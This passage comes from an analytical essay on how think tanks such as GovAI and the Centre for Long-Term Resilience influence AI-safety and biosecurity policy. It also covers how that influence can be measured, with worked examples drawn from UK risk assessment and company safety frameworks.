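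Think tanks and similar groups contributed to these rules at several points. METR proposed responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic adopted the first one. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks then served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. GovAI's Anderljung helped draft the European code, and METR (2025) has since turned that code into an example framework with placeholder sections that any developer may copy. The path from outside proposal to company practice is much clearer here than for any of GovAI's direct recommendations, although many other people worked on the laws and the code.

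Legal rules can still leave a company considerable discretion. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek advice from external experts, and it assesses its own framework each year. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company frameworks, found similar phrases, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", applied to steps as serious as pausing development. A think tank that wants compulsory outside review would have to persuade legislators to require it.

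### Does access soften criticism?

An organisation that advises companies takes a risk if it attacks them. A company can stop asking for its help, and some of GovAI's former fellows now work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders also cannot tell what GovAI's researchers chose not to say in private.

Williams and Freund both worked on GovAI's October 2025 brief, which warned against judging safeguards by what rivals do. A few months later, in another GovAI publication, they reviewed a policy in which Anthropic openly made its stronger safeguards depend on rivals. They write that their first reaction was "rather negative", but that they became more positive "after engaging with it more closely" and largely agree with Anthropic's reasons.

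A sceptic could reasonably call this softening. Access may have influenced Williams and Freund's change of view, though a careful reading of the policy may have too. Their stated reasons were that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards, that the old promise to pause already had an escape clause, and that the new risk reports would cover some models the company used only internally. They still warn that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that it will be "grading its own homework". An organisation mainly anxious to please would probably have left out these warnings.

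Their verdict did not obviously conflict with that of harsher critics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies from outside, gave Anthropic the highest overall mark. But that only ranks Anthropic against other companies, and the best company in a weak field could still be unsafe.

Access to companies is worth the risk to a think tank's independence mainly when it lets researchers verify something they could not otherwise see. People usually defend access by saying that outsiders lack the facts, which is true for some questions. Nobody can check from published documents whether a company followed its own procedures, and even the Future of Life Institute sends companies a questionnaire. But GovAI's brief on rivals and its post on Anthropic rely mainly on published policies, and someone with no contacts at the companies could have written most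 of both.

Anthropic's rules for reviewing its risk reports are meant to give reviewers access without that dependence. A reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its income and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. It sees an almost unredacted report and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. However, Anthropic selects the reviewer, with the trust's approval. Anthropic has to commission a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

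## How do think tanks measure their influence?

Outsiders cannot tell how much GovAI's advice changed companies' safety frameworks, and think tanks that advise governments have similar difficulty measuring their own influence. Still, in a survey of 333 think tanks in 102 countries, 70% said they had directly contributed to a specific public policy in the previous five years (Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán, *State of the Sector Report 2025*, 2025). In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, the political scientist Donald Abelson quotes the head of a Canadian think tank who called measuring its policy impact "virtually impossible". Abelson observes that directors tend to give this more cautious answer to scholars and investigative journalists.

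Influence is hard to measure partly because the word can mean anything from publishing a report to preventing a disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), for example, reports that in 2025 it issued 97 recommendations, held more than 70 working groups, roundtables and workshops, and drew more than 3,000 people to its public events. These figures measure activity and attendance, but not whether anyone carried out a recommendation. It helps to separate five levels of influence.

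| Level | What it means | Example of an indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | What the think tank produced | IST's 97 recommendations | Ten vague recommendations count for more than one good one |
| Reach | Who came across it | IST's 3,000 attendees | The few officials who matter may not be among them |
| Uptake | Visible use by a decision-maker | Anthropic's safety policy names RAND's fourth security level | The user may have already made the decision |
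| Policy change | A new law, rule, budget or company practice | The 70% in the 2025 survey | The change might have happened anyway |
| Reduced risk | A lower chance of catastrophe, or less harm from one | A modelled fall in the yearly chance of an epidemic | Nobody can observe it directly |

Donors who worry about catastrophes care about the last level, but think tanks mostly have figures for the first two.

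### What think tanks count

*Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (Bressan and Hoxtell, 2023) reports that most of the 16 think tanks it studied mainly or only tracked what they put in and what they produced. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, interviewed 19 people at these organisations, which ranged from Brookings to a climate group in South Korea, between May and November 2022. Interviewees most often mentioned counting website visits, downloads and social media followers.

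None of the think tanks claimed to have a system for measuring influence that was useful in all cases, and most doubted the value of at least some of their own figures. Only one had ever hired outsiders to evaluate it, and only once. Interviewees said that they do not have time for evaluation, and that funders who ask for evidence of impact are often unwilling to pay for collecting it.

The study covered only sixteen think tanks, none of which specialises in global catastrophic risk. The German development ministry paid for it, and Bressan and Hoxtell acknowledge that, as think-tank employees, they assume think tanks can do some good. But the main finding is easier to believe because it is unflattering to the people who supplied it.

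A few organisations try harder to measure their influence. One that works to end violent conflicts keeps a database in which staff rate whether each publication or meeting gave its target new knowledge, changed the target's attitude, or led the target to act. The scale roughly follows the difference between conceptual and instrumental use of research. Its obvious defect, which the organisation admits, is that staff grade their own work. They also have to keep updating old entries and decide what to write down about confidential meetings.

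Another think tank follows its proposals through six stages. It decides to work on an issue, checks that it has the expertise, finishes a proposal, refines it with allies, distributes it, and then tracks what its targets do. Only the last stage concerns officials' decisions, so a proposal could complete the first five even if every official ignored it.

### Measuring attention

Figures on attention are easy to collect and compare, which makes them tempting to use. In *Measuring Think Tank Performance*, Clark and Roodman (2013) tried to use them carefully, ranking think tanks' public profiles by social media followers, web traffic, links from other websites, news mentions, and scholarly citations. Their colleagues at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, repeated the exercise with data for 2014.

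The calculation is easy to copy. An analyst divides a think tank's figure by the average for its group and multiplies by five, so that an average organisation scores 5, and then takes the mean of the five scores. Brookings' publications from 2012, for instance, had 3,755 scholarly citations, and the average for the 18 American think tanks was 529.6:

5 × 3,755 ÷ 529.6 ≈ 35.5

The analyst first divides each figure by the think tank's annual spending to adjust for size. This moved RAND from joint sixth to last. RAND spent $275 million a year and had about 15 news mentions per million dollars, while the Pew Research Center, which publishes opinion polls, had about 500. But RAND does much of its research for government clients, who can use a report even if no newspaper mentions it.

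A single large number can also dominate a think tank's score. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, came second before the adjustment for size, but more than half of its score came from its 2.25 million followers on Facebook and Twitter. Without them it would have come third. Citations are also concentrated in a few publications. Eight of Brookings' 264 publications from 2012 drew about two-thirds of its citations.

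Clark and Roodman cautioned readers of their index that "Think tank profile is not think tank impact", a warning quoted by On Think Tanks, the organisation behind the 2025 survey. But in *Bragging by the President* (2013), their president at the Center for Global Development celebrated the centre's second place, adjusted for spending, among 23 international development think tanks.

Expert polls are the usual alternative, and they can produce very different rankings. The libertarian Cato Institute had the highest profile relative to its budget, according to the Center for Global Development, but came only 14th in a well-known University of Pennsylvania poll.

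Measures of output and reach can miss quiet successes. One of Bressan and Hoxtell's interviewees described a two-year project whose recommendations few people read when they came out. The interviewee said the incoming Biden administration later adopted them, but the think tank isn't named, so nobody can check this with the officials concerned. In *What is Think Tank impact?*, Moss describes how a few organisations worked for years to end the World Bank's ban on nuclear power, and succeeded with "zero reports, zero public events", which would have earned them no score for output or reach. In the 2025 survey, Ulloa and colleagues found no correlation between a think tank's spending on communications and whether it reported contributing to a policy.

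### Citations and adopted recommendations

A citation in a government document at least shows that someone who worked on it knew of the research. Databases such as Overton collect documents from governments, parliaments and international bodies, extract the references, and match them to publications. Because officials often cite loosely, an analyst should search for titles as well as authors. The analyst should also remove reports by other think tanks, which these databases may count as policy documents.

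Reading each citing passage takes the most time, but it is necessary because some citations only support a background fact or acknowledge a reply to a consultation. Dates also need checking, since a report published in May cannot have caused a minister to announce a measure in March, although a private draft might have. A citation database will also miss anything officials learned in a closed briefing and never cited.

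Think tanks can also start from their recommendations and track what happens to each one. IST could write down in advance who should act on each of its 97 recommendations, by when, and what would count as full or partial adoption. It could also ask outside forecasters how likely each action already was. Someone with no stake in the result could check the public record two years later.

Heritage made the best-known claim of this kind. In 1980 it gave President Reagan's incoming team a plan with 2,000 recommendations, and it says the administration "adopted or attempted" two-thirds of them. In *Investing in Ideas, Influencing Policy*, Husock (2023) has no doubt that the plan was influential but does not vouch for the count.

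"Attempted" could include a bill that never came to a vote. A bigger problem is that Heritage was advising a president who already shared many of its aims, so some of the measures would have happened without it. Any think tank can raise its adoption rate by recommending what the government is about to do. GCRI sensibly looks for measures that officials already have reasons to take, but this approach could produce a long list of recommendations whose adoption owed little to GCRI.

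Endorsements are even weaker evidence. According to On Think Tanks' *Think tanks and impact* (2025), Damien King, who directs a Jamaican think tank, told a conference about a minister who enthusiastically endorsed one of its reports. A tracker that stopped at the endorsement would have recorded a success, but seven years later the minister had not implemented a single recommendation.

### Asking officials

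Bressan and Hoxtell consider an official's own statement that research shaped a decision to be the only direct measure of impact that think tanks commonly use. Such statements are still imperfect, because officials may give credit out of politeness or forget what influenced them, and some never knew where an idea came from.

A careful interviewer can reduce these problems. It helps if the interviewer does not work for the think tank and begins by asking how the decision came about. An official who then names the think tank unprompted gives stronger evidence of its influence than one who answers yes to "Did the report help?" The interviewer should also speak to officials who rejected the advice, and ask everyone what they would probably have done without it.

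British universities have a financial reason to collect such testimony. Since 2014, the national assessment that helps determine their research funding has counted effects outside academia. Its definition of impact, quoted by Rios Rojas and colleagues, includes "any effect on, change or benefit to" the economy, society and public policy. Each university chooses its cases of impact, names the research behind each one, and supplies evidence.

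In the summary of its case study for the 2021 assessment, CSER claimed to have created a parliamentary group on future generations and inspired a campaign for a bill. It also claimed to have changed international norms on publishing AI research and on assessing risks. Most ambitiously, it claimed to have led governments and AI businesses around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures to reduce it.

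The claim about the parliamentary group is the easiest to accept, because CSER researchers helped recruit its members, but neither the group nor the campaign is a policy change. The claim about governments around the world would matter most if true. To test it, an evaluator would need to know which measures CSER meant, who decided on them, and what else those people had read, because many others were warning about AI and pandemics in the same years.

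Even well-supported case studies cannot show how often research has an effect, because universities submit their successes and leave out the briefings that changed nothing.

### Testing a claim step by step

Evaluators often cannot run an experiment on a single policy decision, so some use contribution analysis. They set out each step by which the research is supposed to have influenced the decision, gather evidence for each step, and list other explanations. They then look for more evidence where the account is weakest and revise it. This lets them judge whether the research plausibly contributed, but not what percentage of the credit the think tank deserves.

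RAND's five security levels for AI models are a good example. After RAND published the levels, companies were supposed to write them into their policies and spend more on security, and their models would then be harder to steal. Anthropic's policy refers to RAND's fourth level, which is evidence that companies wrote the levels into their policies. To check whether spending rose, an evaluator would want security budgets from before and after. To check whether models became harder to steal, the evaluator would want the results of simulated break-ins. The evaluator would also have to consider whether customers, governments or the companies' own fear of theft would have led to the same spending. On the public evidence, RAND gave at least one company a standard to refer to, but it is unclear whether any model became harder to steal as a result.

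Process tracing is better suited to a single disputed link. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator asks how likely it would be if the think tank had made a difference, and how likely if it had not. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development, a few weeks after Williams and Freund had complained in a GovAI post that this was unclear. If Anthropic had drafted the clarification before the post appeared, GovAI's claim to have prompted it would fail. If the post came first, the claim remains possible, but other people who criticised the policy around then could make the same claim. An email in which the drafter quoted the post would be much stronger evidence.

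Some invented numbers show how much stronger. Suppose an evaluator starts by giving a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that the post was a cause. The timing is 1.2 times as likely if the post was a cause as if it was not, and the email 20 times as likely. The evaluator multiplies the odds by these figures:

timing alone: 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is a 23% chance

email alone: 0.25 × 20 = 5, which is an 83% chance

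Think tanks usually have some evidence of their influence, such as the timing of a government decision. Other people hold evidence such as emails, although a freedom-of-information request sometimes gets a government to release it.

### What would have happened otherwise

When many contributors shape a policy, it is difficult to divide responsibility among them. Evaluators call this the attribution problem. John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, compared it to a celebrity paternity dispute in which several men said they were the father, but said that public policy has "no equivalent of a DNA test".

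On Think Tanks, which reports the comparison, describes several ways a claim of influence can be wrong even when a minister cites the study. The minister may have already decided and used the study as justification. Another organisation may have been making the same argument. Or the government might have reached the same policy a few years later without the study.

All of these are claims about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the think tank. A simple formula shows why it matters:

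benefit = (chance of the policy with the think tank − chance without it) × reduction in the probability of catastrophe × harm avoided

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would reduce by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a pandemic killing 100 million people over ten years. The law would then prevent an expected 0.001 × 100 million = 100,000 deaths. A think tank can claim credit only for the share of those prevented deaths that depends on its work.

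| Chance of the law with the think tank | Chance without it | Difference | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30 points | 30,000 |
| 30% | 20% | 10 points | 10,000 |
| 30% | 29% | 1 point | 1,000 |
| 30% | 35% | −5 points | −5,000 |

In the last row, the think tank did harm, perhaps by drawing opponents' attention to a law that would otherwise have passed quietly. If the law passes, the public record could still look the same in every row, with a report, a hearing, a vote and a minister who thanks the think tank. A donor couldn't tell from that record whether the think tank had reduced expected deaths by 30,000 or increased them by 5,000.

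The estimate also depends on when the law would have passed without the think tank. If it would have passed two years later anyway, the think tank added only two years of protection. Assuming the risk is spread evenly over the decade, that prevents 20,000 expected deaths rather than 100,000.

Think tanks' individual shares of credit also do not always add up to the total benefit. If a law needed the support of two think tanks to pass, each can truthfully claim the whole benefit. If the support of either one would have been enough, neither made a difference on its own, although together they produced the whole benefit. A donor who supports both and adds up their claims could therefore count each prevented death twice or not at all. For a coalition like the one that worked on the World Bank, evaluating the group makes more sense.

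The formula is also less informative when the harm is enormous. If the think tank in the example cost $2 million and raised the chance of the law by one percentage point, it spent $2,000 per death avoided. At a tenth of a point, it would still have spent only $20,000 per death, compared with the US government figure of $8.75 million per life that Righetti used. Almost any positive guess about the increase justifies the budget, so a good result is little evidence that the guess is accurate. The formula works better for comparing two projects on the same danger, because the harm is the same for both and they differ only in the other two terms.

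### Why results cannot settle it

Evaluators can sometimes judge a policy on an ordinary problem by its results. Husock, a former research vice president of the Manhattan Institute, credits a style of policing the institute promoted with a sharp fall in New York's violent crime in the 1990s. A sceptic can compare New York with cities that policed differently, and crime fell in many of those too. A policy against global catastrophe affects the whole world, so evaluators have no unaffected place to compare. Such catastrophes are also so rare that the absence of one is little evidence that the policy worked.

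Suppose a policy halves a yearly risk of 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then:

with the policy: 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95%

without it: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Ten years without a catastrophe are likely whether or not the policy worked, so someone who began 50% confident that it worked should be 51% confident at the end. Reaching 95% confidence on this evidence alone would take about 585 years without a catastrophe, and even if the policy worked, there would be only a 5% chance of a run that long.

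Neither a catastrophe nor decades without one would settle whether a policy worked. A catastrophe would be twice as likely in any given year without an effective policy as with one, so after it happened, someone who had been undecided should lower their confidence that the policy worked from 50% to 33%.

Researchers can learn more by testing parts of a policy. If a law requires companies to screen orders for dangerous DNA, authorised researchers could place test orders before and after it takes effect and count how many get through. They would have results within months, but would still need a model to estimate from them how much the law changed the yearly risk, since an attacker turned away by one supplier may try another or make the DNA at home.

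On Think Tanks proposes judging a think tank by whether its strategy made sense for its aims and whether it carried the strategy out properly. This suits work on rare events because the work can be judged good even if it fails. But a think tank can easily invent a sensible strategy afterwards. One that wants to be judged this way should publish its reasoning, including its estimate of what would happen without its work, before it knows the outcome.

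### Influence or usefulness?

In a 2025 survey by Ulloa and colleagues, 70% of the think tanks that replied said they had contributed to policy. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The survey went to more than 3,000 contacts, and about one in nine replied. If each contact represents one think tank, those that claimed a contribution make up less than 8% of the organisations invited. Think tanks with a success to report may also have been more willing to answer. They needed to have contributed to only one policy in five years, and nobody checked their claims with officials. In high-income countries, where most catastrophic-risk think tanks work, the share claiming a contribution was 62%.

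Organisations with their own evaluation team were about 2.5 times more likely to report a contribution, with size and budget held constant. This figure probably refers to odds, which would mean something like 82% of organisations with a team reporting a contribution, compared with 65% of those without. Ulloa and colleagues suggest that such teams may help a think tank learn what works, or may simply be better at finding successes to report.

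The share was 77% in 2024, but the fall may reflect a change in which organisations answered the survey rather than a loss of influence. The survey began to record which organisation gave which answers only in 2026, according to On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report* (2026). One participant in that discussion also suggested that weaker organisations may drop out of the survey over time.

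On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024) argues against judging think tanks by influence at all, because politics, public opinion and luck always outweigh their advice. For example, the British government merged its aid ministry into the Foreign Office even though every British think tank on international development opposed the plan. A better test, the paper argues, is whether people find a think tank useful. A think tank can supply evidence and ideas, train future officials, give opponents a place to talk, or float a proposal that a politician cannot yet risk supporting.

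Such a test can be very simple. Guy Lodge, then at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning British think tank, watched for three warning signs: the usual funders turning down new ideas too often, the Conservative government of the day going more than a week or two without asking for a briefing or an informal talk, and the progressive press no longer picking up the institute's work.

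Neither a list of defeats nor a list of victories can show how often think tanks matter. A think tank can observe whether its work is useful, for example by checking this month whether an official came back with another question, but it can only estimate its influence. Claims of influence can also do damage. On Think Tanks calls them political acts, because a think tank that takes credit for a decision is claiming power over the person who made it. An organisation with real access may prefer to keep quiet, so public claims could understate some think tanks' influence as well as exaggerate others'.

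Usefulness is a poor test on its own, however, because much depends on who finds the think tank useful. The list in the 2024 article includes lending credibility to politicians, giving funders access to powerful people, and taking the blame when an idea fails, and a think tank could do all three without making anyone safer.

The problem is worse for catastrophic risk, since the people a policy would save do not know who they are, so they cannot say that the work was useful to them. Officials can say whether they found it useful, but they may not welcome a warning if acting on it would cost money or delay a promising technology. Lodge's three signs would not distinguish a think tank that had nothing to offer from one whose advice was correct but unwelcome. A donor could also ask when the think tank last told an official something unwelcome, and what the official did next.

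## What can be traced to think tanks in British policy?

CLTR is a good test case because it has concentrated on one government and published proposals that anyone can compare with later policy. Founders Pledge, which supports CLTR and recommends charities to donors, credits it in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* with contributing to the Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy, the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, and two changes in how the British government assesses national risks.

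A claim that CLTR influenced a decision is documented if officials or public papers connect its work to that decision. It is plausible if the decision resembles what CLTR asked for and CLTR had a chance to make its case, but other people's influence could also explain the resemblance. It is unsupported if the change did not happen, or if the record suggests someone else was responsible.

### The proposals of June 2021

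*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) listed actions for the British government to take within a year and gave cost estimates for many of them. Toby Ord, a philosopher, was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Angus Mercer, who had worked in the international development ministry, and Sophie Dannreuther, who had worked in the Cabinet Office, ran CLTR. Four other researchers from the Oxford institute, three from CSER in Cambridge and one from OpenAI also contributed. One of the Oxford four, Markus Anderljung, later helped draft the European code of practice on AI.

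| Proposal | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| A government chief risk officer, with risk units in ministries and an independent institute to check their work | £8.3 million |
| One body responsible for preparing for every kind of biological threat | £1 million |
| A Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer between scientists and the security services | £1 million |
| Better tracking of progress in AI | £600,000 |
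| Free computing power for AI safety research and socially useful AI | £35 million |

Including a few smaller items, the proposals with a stated cost total about £53 million a year, two-thirds of it for the computing power. Proposals without a stated cost include screening every order for synthetic DNA and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

The timing was good, but it makes credit harder to assign. The government had published its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy in March 2021, promising a national resilience strategy and an outside review of the national risk assessment. It had also announced that it would revise its biological security strategy. Ord and colleagues acknowledged these plans and aimed their proposals at them. Some change was therefore coming whatever CLTR did, so its credit depends on whether it changed the content.

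### From two years to five

Founders Pledge says CLTR contributed to several policy changes, including "increasing the time horizon" of the National Security Risk Assessment from two years to five. The assessment is a classified document in which officials score the likelihood and impact of the main dangers facing Britain. The claim about its time horizon can be checked more closely than other claims of think tank influence on British policy.

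The horizon matters most for dangers that are growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one danger has a steady 1% chance of happening each year. Another starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, as a danger from a new technology might:

steady danger: 2.0% over two years, 4.9% over five

growing danger: 0.3% over two years, 3.1% over five

Over two years, the steady danger looks almost seven times as likely as the growing one, but over five years their likelihoods are fairly close. Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office explained the use of the shorter period to a House of Lords inquiry, saying that the direction of a risk becomes more uncertain over longer periods.

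*Future Proof* makes a related complaint, that the assessment tends to leave out future and low-probability risks, but does not list the two-year limit among the three technical flaws it identifies. Others objected to the limit directly. In December 2021, the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which quotes Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, and the researcher Carina Fearnley also criticised the limit. The committee concluded that a two-year period was wrong for some risks.

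CLTR asked for this change in a joint paper, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022), which urged the government to extend the horizon "well beyond two years". But the paper appeared in February 2022, two months after the Lords report, and it quotes the committee on the short horizon.

In the Resilience Framework of December 2022, the UK Government said it would look to measure some risks over five years "where appropriate". It said it had reviewed the assessment with the Royal Academy of Engineering. The following month Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a Cabinet Office minister, told the Lords that the committee's recommendations and the academy's review had both informed the changes. She did not mention CLTR in the speech, which appears in Parliament's official record, Hansard, under the title *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

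The Royal Academy of Engineering cannot claim sole credit for the five-year period either. Its *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* recommends that organisations set the timeline for assessing risks according to need instead of using a standard interval, so it did not ask for five years specifically. The University of Sheffield also claims some of the credit in *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*, because a Sheffield researcher led the academy's work. The government was also partly returning to a period it had used before. According to the Lords report, the 2017 public risk register rated pandemics by their likelihood over the next five years.

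The change was also smaller than Founders Pledge's recommendation to donors suggests, because the recommendation does not mention that the longer period applies only to some risks. The 2023 register uses five years for accidents and natural hazards but keeps two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber-attacks, according to Professional Security's *What experts say about risks*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomes the longer period in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* and states that it applies to "non-malicious" risks.

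The exception covers one of CLTR's main concerns. *Future Proof* warns about both accidental laboratory leaks and deliberate attacks with engineered viruses. If each had a 1% chance of happening every year, the leak would now have a likelihood of 4.9% and the attack 2.0%, because the leak is assessed over a longer period. The government said in the framework that it would look for the best way to show risks with different periods on one chart. Unless officials allow for the difference, deliberate attacks could look less important compared with accidents than they did before.

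Documents show that the government lengthened the horizon for some risks, and CLTR plausibly contributed to the change. In its response to the Lords, the UK Government said that several hundred people and organisations, including academic groups and parliamentarians, had contributed to the review of the assessment, and CLTR may have been among them. But the chief scientific adviser, a Lords committee and the academy were also involved, so the government would probably have lengthened the horizon without CLTR.

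### The people behind the Lords report

The official credits may understate the influence of researchers close to CLTR, because some of them gave evidence to the Lords inquiry. Cassidy Nelson, who was on CLTR's board, and Piers Millett both contributed to *Future Proof*, and the committee quoted both by name. They almost certainly testified before *Future Proof* appeared, because the committee numbered its questions in order and the questions they answered came early in an inquiry that ran until June 2021.

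Seven public figures endorsed *Future Proof* in its opening pages. Of these, Lord Rees and Lord Browne sat on the committee, and Lord Harris and Oliver Letwin testified to it. Rees had co-founded CSER, where Browne was a visiting researcher. Neville-Rolfe told the Lords that Rees had "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" the committee's report.

Researchers and politicians from this circle therefore helped to produce a report that, according to a minister, influenced the national risk assessment. This is stronger evidence than anything that connects CLTR itself to the change. But Rees was a peer and a former president of the Royal Society who had warned about these dangers for years, and he did not need a think tank to be heard. The committee also took evidence from 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions, many of them from insurers, engineers and emergency planners.

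The government paid its clearest public compliment to an Oxford institute in July 2021, when the Cabinet Office asked for evidence on its resilience strategy. In a passage quoted in the joint paper of 2022, the minister Penny Mordaunt named the "Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity" as an example of a body officials should learn from. She got the name slightly wrong but clearly meant Ord's institute. This is good evidence that ministers knew about the research, though she did not commit the government to any of the proposals.

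### The chief risk officer

The largest of the proposed reforms to government failed. Ord and colleagues wanted to copy the "three lines of defence" that many companies use to manage risk. Ministries would manage their own risks as the first line. The chief risk officer would be the second, and could assign a risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute would be the third, and would check the work of the other two. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021), which set out the plan, called for eight new risk units in ministries. At the two to six civil servants per unit that *Future Proof* suggests, the units would need 16 to 48 people in total.

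The Lords committee took up part of this idea, recommending an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer, with outside experts to challenge its work. Nelson and Millett's evidence may have influenced this, but chief risk officers were already common in business, and the committee had heard from professional risk managers. The UK Government replied that it would consider the office and the new post as part of a wider reform of its risk management.

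The government then created a Head of Resilience instead of a chief risk officer. Under the framework, this official guides good practice and tests plans, but "will not duplicate or cut across" the responsibilities of existing senior officials. A chief risk officer would have been useful largely because the post would have cut across those responsibilities. Neville-Rolfe told the Lords that the government had decided against setting up a new body but was addressing "the spirit" of the recommendation.

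CLTR did not claim this as a success. It complained that the framework mentioned neither the three lines of defence nor a chief risk officer, and that ministries still had too much control over checking their own work. Another parliamentary committee had also called for a chief risk officer, but a witness later told it that this "has not happened", according to the UK Parliament transcript. CLTR has since asked again for the post and an independent institute.

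There is therefore no evidence that CLTR changed who is accountable for extreme risks. Two parliamentary committees backed the central idea, so it did not fail for lack of attention. The government probably received the two proposals differently in large part because a longer horizon changes how officials fill in a form, whereas a chief risk officer would have taken some control away from ministers and their departments.

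### The defence and biological strategies

Founders Pledge says that CLTR advised the Ministry of Defence on its AI strategy and that the ministry adopted many of CLTR's recommendations. As evidence, it says the strategy describes AI as a potential extreme risk and proposes "various positive safety measures". Founders Pledge does not name an official who confirms CLTR's role.

Ord and colleagues wanted Britain to promise not to put AI into nuclear command and control systems, and to persuade other countries to do the same. In the strategy, published in June 2022, the ministry promised instead to keep nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI. This promise is weaker because it allows AI in the systems that inform a decision, as long as a person makes it. It is closer to a recommendation from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, quoted in *Future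 Proof*, that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

British officials could have taken their wording from the American commission, from their own existing policy, or from a compromise with people who wanted a complete ban. CLTR plausibly contributed to the strategy, but the nuclear promise does not show that the ministry accepted CLTR's proposal.

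The evidence of influence is stronger for biological security. Founders Pledge says that CLTR helped the Cabinet Office with the new strategy and that the strategy included CLTR's recommendations. *Future Proof* had proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring together government, universities and business. In June 2023 the government announced a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council with much the same purpose.

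A match this close is hard to dismiss as chance, but an official could have arrived at the name without *Future Proof*. Britain already had a Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which *Future Proof* recommends as a model, and the official could have known of it independently. An early draft of the strategy or an email that mentioned *Future Proof* would settle the question. Without such a document, CLTR's influence on the council is plausible, and more likely than its influence on the nuclear promise.

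Others had also pressed for a new biological strategy. In December 2020 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy called for a national centre for biosecurity. The government had declined to accept that recommendation by the time *Future Proof* made a similar one. The Lords committee later found that officials had not fully carried out the 2018 strategy, and asked for a new one with an implementation plan. It quoted Millett, who had said that simply carrying out the existing strategy "would go a long way" towards closing the gaps. So CLTR cannot take credit for Britain having a new strategy, though it may have shaped parts of the text.

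### Slow dangers and sudden ones

Founders Pledge also partly attributes a second change in risk assessment to CLTR: a new exercise to identify "chronic" risks. The government defines these as long-term problems, such as climate change, that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. Acute risks, by contrast, are events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack.

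The Lords committee complained in 2021 that the national assessment failed to account for chronic risks, and the government said in the 2022 framework that it would treat them separately. It did so in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025. The analysis covers 26 risks, including the effects of AI and the expansion of engineering biology, two of CLTR's main subjects. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed the method, and in their account of it they thank outside experts but do not name them.

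CLTR had itself asked the government two years earlier to include extreme risks and to look 15 to 25 years ahead. The published analysis partly does this. It explores how each risk might develop and advises organisations to imagine the consequences over "20 years and beyond". But it does not estimate the likelihood of a disaster, such as an AI catastrophe, because its designers thought that probabilities worked poorly for such gradual problems.

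The exercise is documented, and CLTR plausibly helped to bring it about, but CLTR has had only partial success on AI. In its response to the 2023 register, it objected that AI was missing from the acute risks, although AI could also contribute to accidents and cyber-attacks. The government's *Resilience to long term trends and transitions to 2050* page names AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Treating AI as a slow problem encourages officials to think about jobs, skills and dependence on a few companies, and gives them less reason to plan for a sudden emergency, such as an AI system disabling part of the electricity grid.

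### Incidents, emergencies and an AI bill

CLTR has since concentrated on this gap. In 2024 it warned that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, such as failures in public services or criminal misuse of a model. Regulators collect some reports, but each covers only its own field. CLTR recommended three steps, according to UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news site. The government would first report incidents involving its own use of AI, which CLTR called "low hanging fruit". It would then ask regulators and other experts where the worst gaps were, and build a team in the department to investigate incidents, perhaps with a trial database.

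These requests were modest. The first did not need a new law, because officials could have added incidents to an existing standard for reporting how public bodies use algorithms. Yet in September 2025 CLTR was still asking for a legal duty on AI companies to report serious incidents, so the government had evidently not imposed one by then. The evidence therefore does not support a claim that CLTR had secured general incident reporting.

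The same September 2025 report contained CLTR's proposal for emergency powers. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Nathan Gevao's summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes its central claim that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". CLTR wanted ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. It also proposed a national AI security strategy like the one for biological threats, and wanted companies to take part in regular exercises.

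Ministers already have broad emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but they also need to be ready to use them. When a dam above the town of Whaley Bridge partly collapsed in 2019, the police did not use the Act when they asked about 1,500 people to leave their homes, and a few refused. In an AI emergency, officials would also have to know which company to call, what to ask it to switch off, and whether hospitals or power stations depended on the same model. CLTR's proposals for exercises and information would help with that even if the existing law turned out to be broad enough.

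Both the reporting duty and the emergency powers depended on frontier AI legislation. When Burges Salmon published its summary, the government was understood to be preparing an AI bill but had not announced its scope, content or consultation date. At that point, ministers had not committed to any part of CLTR's detailed public request.

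## What can be traced to think tanks in American policy?

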